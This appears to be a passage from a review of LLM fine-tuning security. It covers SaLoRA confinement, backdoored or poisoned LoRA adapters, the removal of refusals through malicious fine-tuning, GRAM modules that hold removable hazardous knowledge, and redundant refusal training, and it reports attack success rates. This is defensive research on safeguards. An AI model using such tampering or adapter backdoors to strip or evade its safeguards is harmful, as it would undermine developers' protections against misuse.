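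SaLoRA adds a fixed safety module and keeps the customer's update away from the directions that matter for safety. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Fine-tuning with SaLoRA on harmless data raised the refusal rate from 82% to 99%. Ordinary LoRA also raised it, to 95%, so harmless data doesn't always weaken safeguards. When 5% of the data was harmful, attacks on models trained with ordinary LoRA succeeded 94–96% of the time, and SaLoRA reduced the success rate only to 84% on Llama and 88% on a Qwen model. Freezing the weights that Wei and colleagues had linked to safety helped only against very light training.

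So this kind of confinement is better at protecting a careless customer's model than at stopping a malicious customer. It also makes the service easier to manage, because the company can test each customer's adapter and delete a bad one without changing the model that customers share. Without confinement, the company could do the same by storing a full copy of the model for each customer, but that would cost much more.

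### Someone who swaps an adapter

An adapter distributed as a separate file gives an attacker something small to replace. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs carry hundreds of thousands of adapters, which users often deploy after a quick check at most, and shows that poisoned training data can reliably give an adapter a backdoor. A publisher can also remove safeguards without meaning to. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) describes adapters trained on a specialist subject without safety examples, which leave the combined model without its refusals.

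Attackers can put backdoors in complete models too, and full fine-tuning may make this easier. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) finds that LoRA resists backdoors better than full fine-tuning, and recommends the lowest rank that still performs well enough. But it also finds that LoRA is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which aims to degrade the model generally.

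A genuine hash from the developer would expose a swapped adapter or a swapped model equally well. With confinement, the user can also learn where the change is. If the base file matches and the adapter doesn't, the frozen weights are intact and the user needs to replace only the adapter. For the earlier example of rank-16 attention adapters, that means downloading about 34 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. If the adapter has been merged into the model, the rank check described earlier should reveal unrestricted retraining, but not a different update of the permitted rank.

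Developers can sometimes repair a model without the original file. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the directions associated with refusal to suppress backdoors in suspect adapters without knowing their triggers. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on a single safety example fully restored a model's safeguards, even after fine-tuning on large amounts of harmful data, and attributes this to the safety signal's low rank. Restoring safeguards can therefore take little effort even without confinement, but reloading a known adapter is more certain because it returns exactly the model the developer tested.

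Restoring safeguards only helps people who want them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a company hosting its own model can give every user a fix, but a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people running copies choose to install it.

### A developer who keeps the weights private

People who can use a model only through its developer's website or programming interface cannot remove an adapter, so the main risk is theft. A thief who obtained the base model and a separate adapter could leave the adapter out. If post-training had not been confined, the thief would have to pay for retraining, but a few hundred dollars is hardly an obstacle for someone able to steal a leading model's weights.

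Separate adapters do create one new risk, which is that someone accidentally runs the base model without them. Merging them into the base model avoids this, and the developer can still keep separate copies of both parts for auditors.

Small updates are useful for maintaining safeguards because new jailbreaks keep appearing. Mou and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in three rounds, adding a new group of jailbreaks each time. LoRA refusal training reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 18.30% to 1.50% and left the model's maths score unchanged. Full fine-tuning reduced the success rate to 8.65%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 54.48% to 44.65%. But the full fine-tuning used DPO, so the difference may come partly from the training method. Small updates would also help an auditor, since each round leaves a separate record of what changed.

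### Putting dangerous knowledge in the removable part

Removing part of a model can also make it safer. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) put dangerous knowledge into separate parts of a model so that a developer could withhold it (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project by AE Studio and Anthropic). For example, a vetted biosecurity laboratory might get a model with advanced virology knowledge, while everyone else got the same model without it.

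GRAM applies gradient routing during pretraining. Before training, the developer adds a small module of extra neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, both the virology module and the general weights contribute to the prediction, but training always updates the module and only sometimes updates the general weights. When the model trains on general text, training always updates the general weights. Training also occasionally switches on a random module, so that the model works whichever modules are present later. Deleting a module is meant to remove the model's knowledge of its subject.

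To measure what remains, Roland and colleagues compare each model with a baseline trained on all the data:

compute ratio = (training the baseline needed to reach the same prediction error) / (the baseline's full training).

A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts a subject as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general data and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. "Filtering" means training a separate model for each combination of subjects. "Filtering plus LoRA" trains one model without the sensitive subjects and adds those subjects through adapters, which is also a kind of confinement. MaxEnt is an unlearning method applied to a finished model.

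| Method | General data | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

GRAM performed almost as well as filtering, with one training run instead of five. Malicious fine-tuning recovered only a little of the knowledge that GRAM had removed, but most of what MaxEnt had removed. Unlearning with MaxEnt had apparently only suppressed the knowledge.

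Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At the smallest size, removing virology left a ratio of 0.704, and malicious fine-tuning raised it to 1.089, so removal gave no lasting protection. At 5 billion parameters, the ratio rose only from 0.420 to 0.448. Each ratio is relative to a baseline of the same size, however, and in absolute terms the larger models still contained more knowledge of the removed subject. The results for the two largest sizes come from single runs.

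LoRA did about as well as GRAM in these tests, but worse in two others. With all four sensitive subjects switched on at once, the ratio on general data was 0.902 for GRAM and 0.761 for LoRA. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.600 for GRAM and about 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering. In GRAM, the unlabelled sensitive text had presumably gone mostly into the right modules, much like the absorption effect in earlier work on gradient routing.

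Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. The experiments measured prediction error, not the ability to carry out dangerous tasks, and it is still unclear how to turn such a model into an assistant. Even so, the experiments show that removability is neither good nor bad for safety in itself. A developer who wants both easier audits and protection against misuse could put hazardous knowledge in parts it can withhold, and avoid putting refusals in parts other people can leave out.

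### Spreading safety behaviour through the model

Several groups propose spreading refusal across more neurons instead of confining it to a few. In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards are fragile because they concentrate in a few neurons. Their method finds the neurons most involved in recognising harmful requests, switches them off, and trains the model to refuse without them, then repeats this as other neurons take over. They report almost no successful attacks across three models. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) takes a similar approach, but also switches off other neurons at random so that safety doesn't come to depend on a new small group.

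In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) do the same with directions instead of neurons. In each of ten rounds, they find a direction that controls refusal, then train the model to refuse with that direction and all the earlier ones switched off. Across five models and six jailbreak methods, attacks on the models trained this way succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 2.1–11.1% for four other defences. The gap with the best of the four was not statistically significant, but Coalson and Hong's models answered more harmless requests. In Llama 3 8B, switching off all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When the training had let the model keep relying on earlier directions, the figure was 97%.

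These methods protect against jailbreaks and against someone disabling selected parts of the model, but an open-weight model has to withstand more than that. One of the defended models in TamperBench used ReFAT, an earlier method that trains a model to refuse even when a refusal direction is switched off. Like the other 20, it scored above 0.74 after the most effective tampering. Spreading safeguards out may make them harder to remove by disabling parts of the model without making them much harder to remove by further training.

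A developer can spread refusals across many directions without changing every weight. Coalson and Hong got nearly the same results with rank-128 adapters, which contain about 5% as many parameters as the model. The developer could therefore confine the update and still make the refusals redundant. An auditor could still check that nothing else had changed, but would have far more to read. Rank-128 adapters on all 224 matrices of Llama 3 8B have 28,672 pairs of detector and response, compared with 224 at rank 1.

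Redundancy also makes it harder to explain the safeguards completely. If a model has ten independent ways of refusing and an auditor has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The real odds may be worse, because the last five directions in Coalson and Hong's Llama model showed almost no activity on harmful prompts. They suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which tools that look for directions can't detect. An auditor could still test whether the model refuses, but would find it harder to tell which parts of the update produce the refusals.
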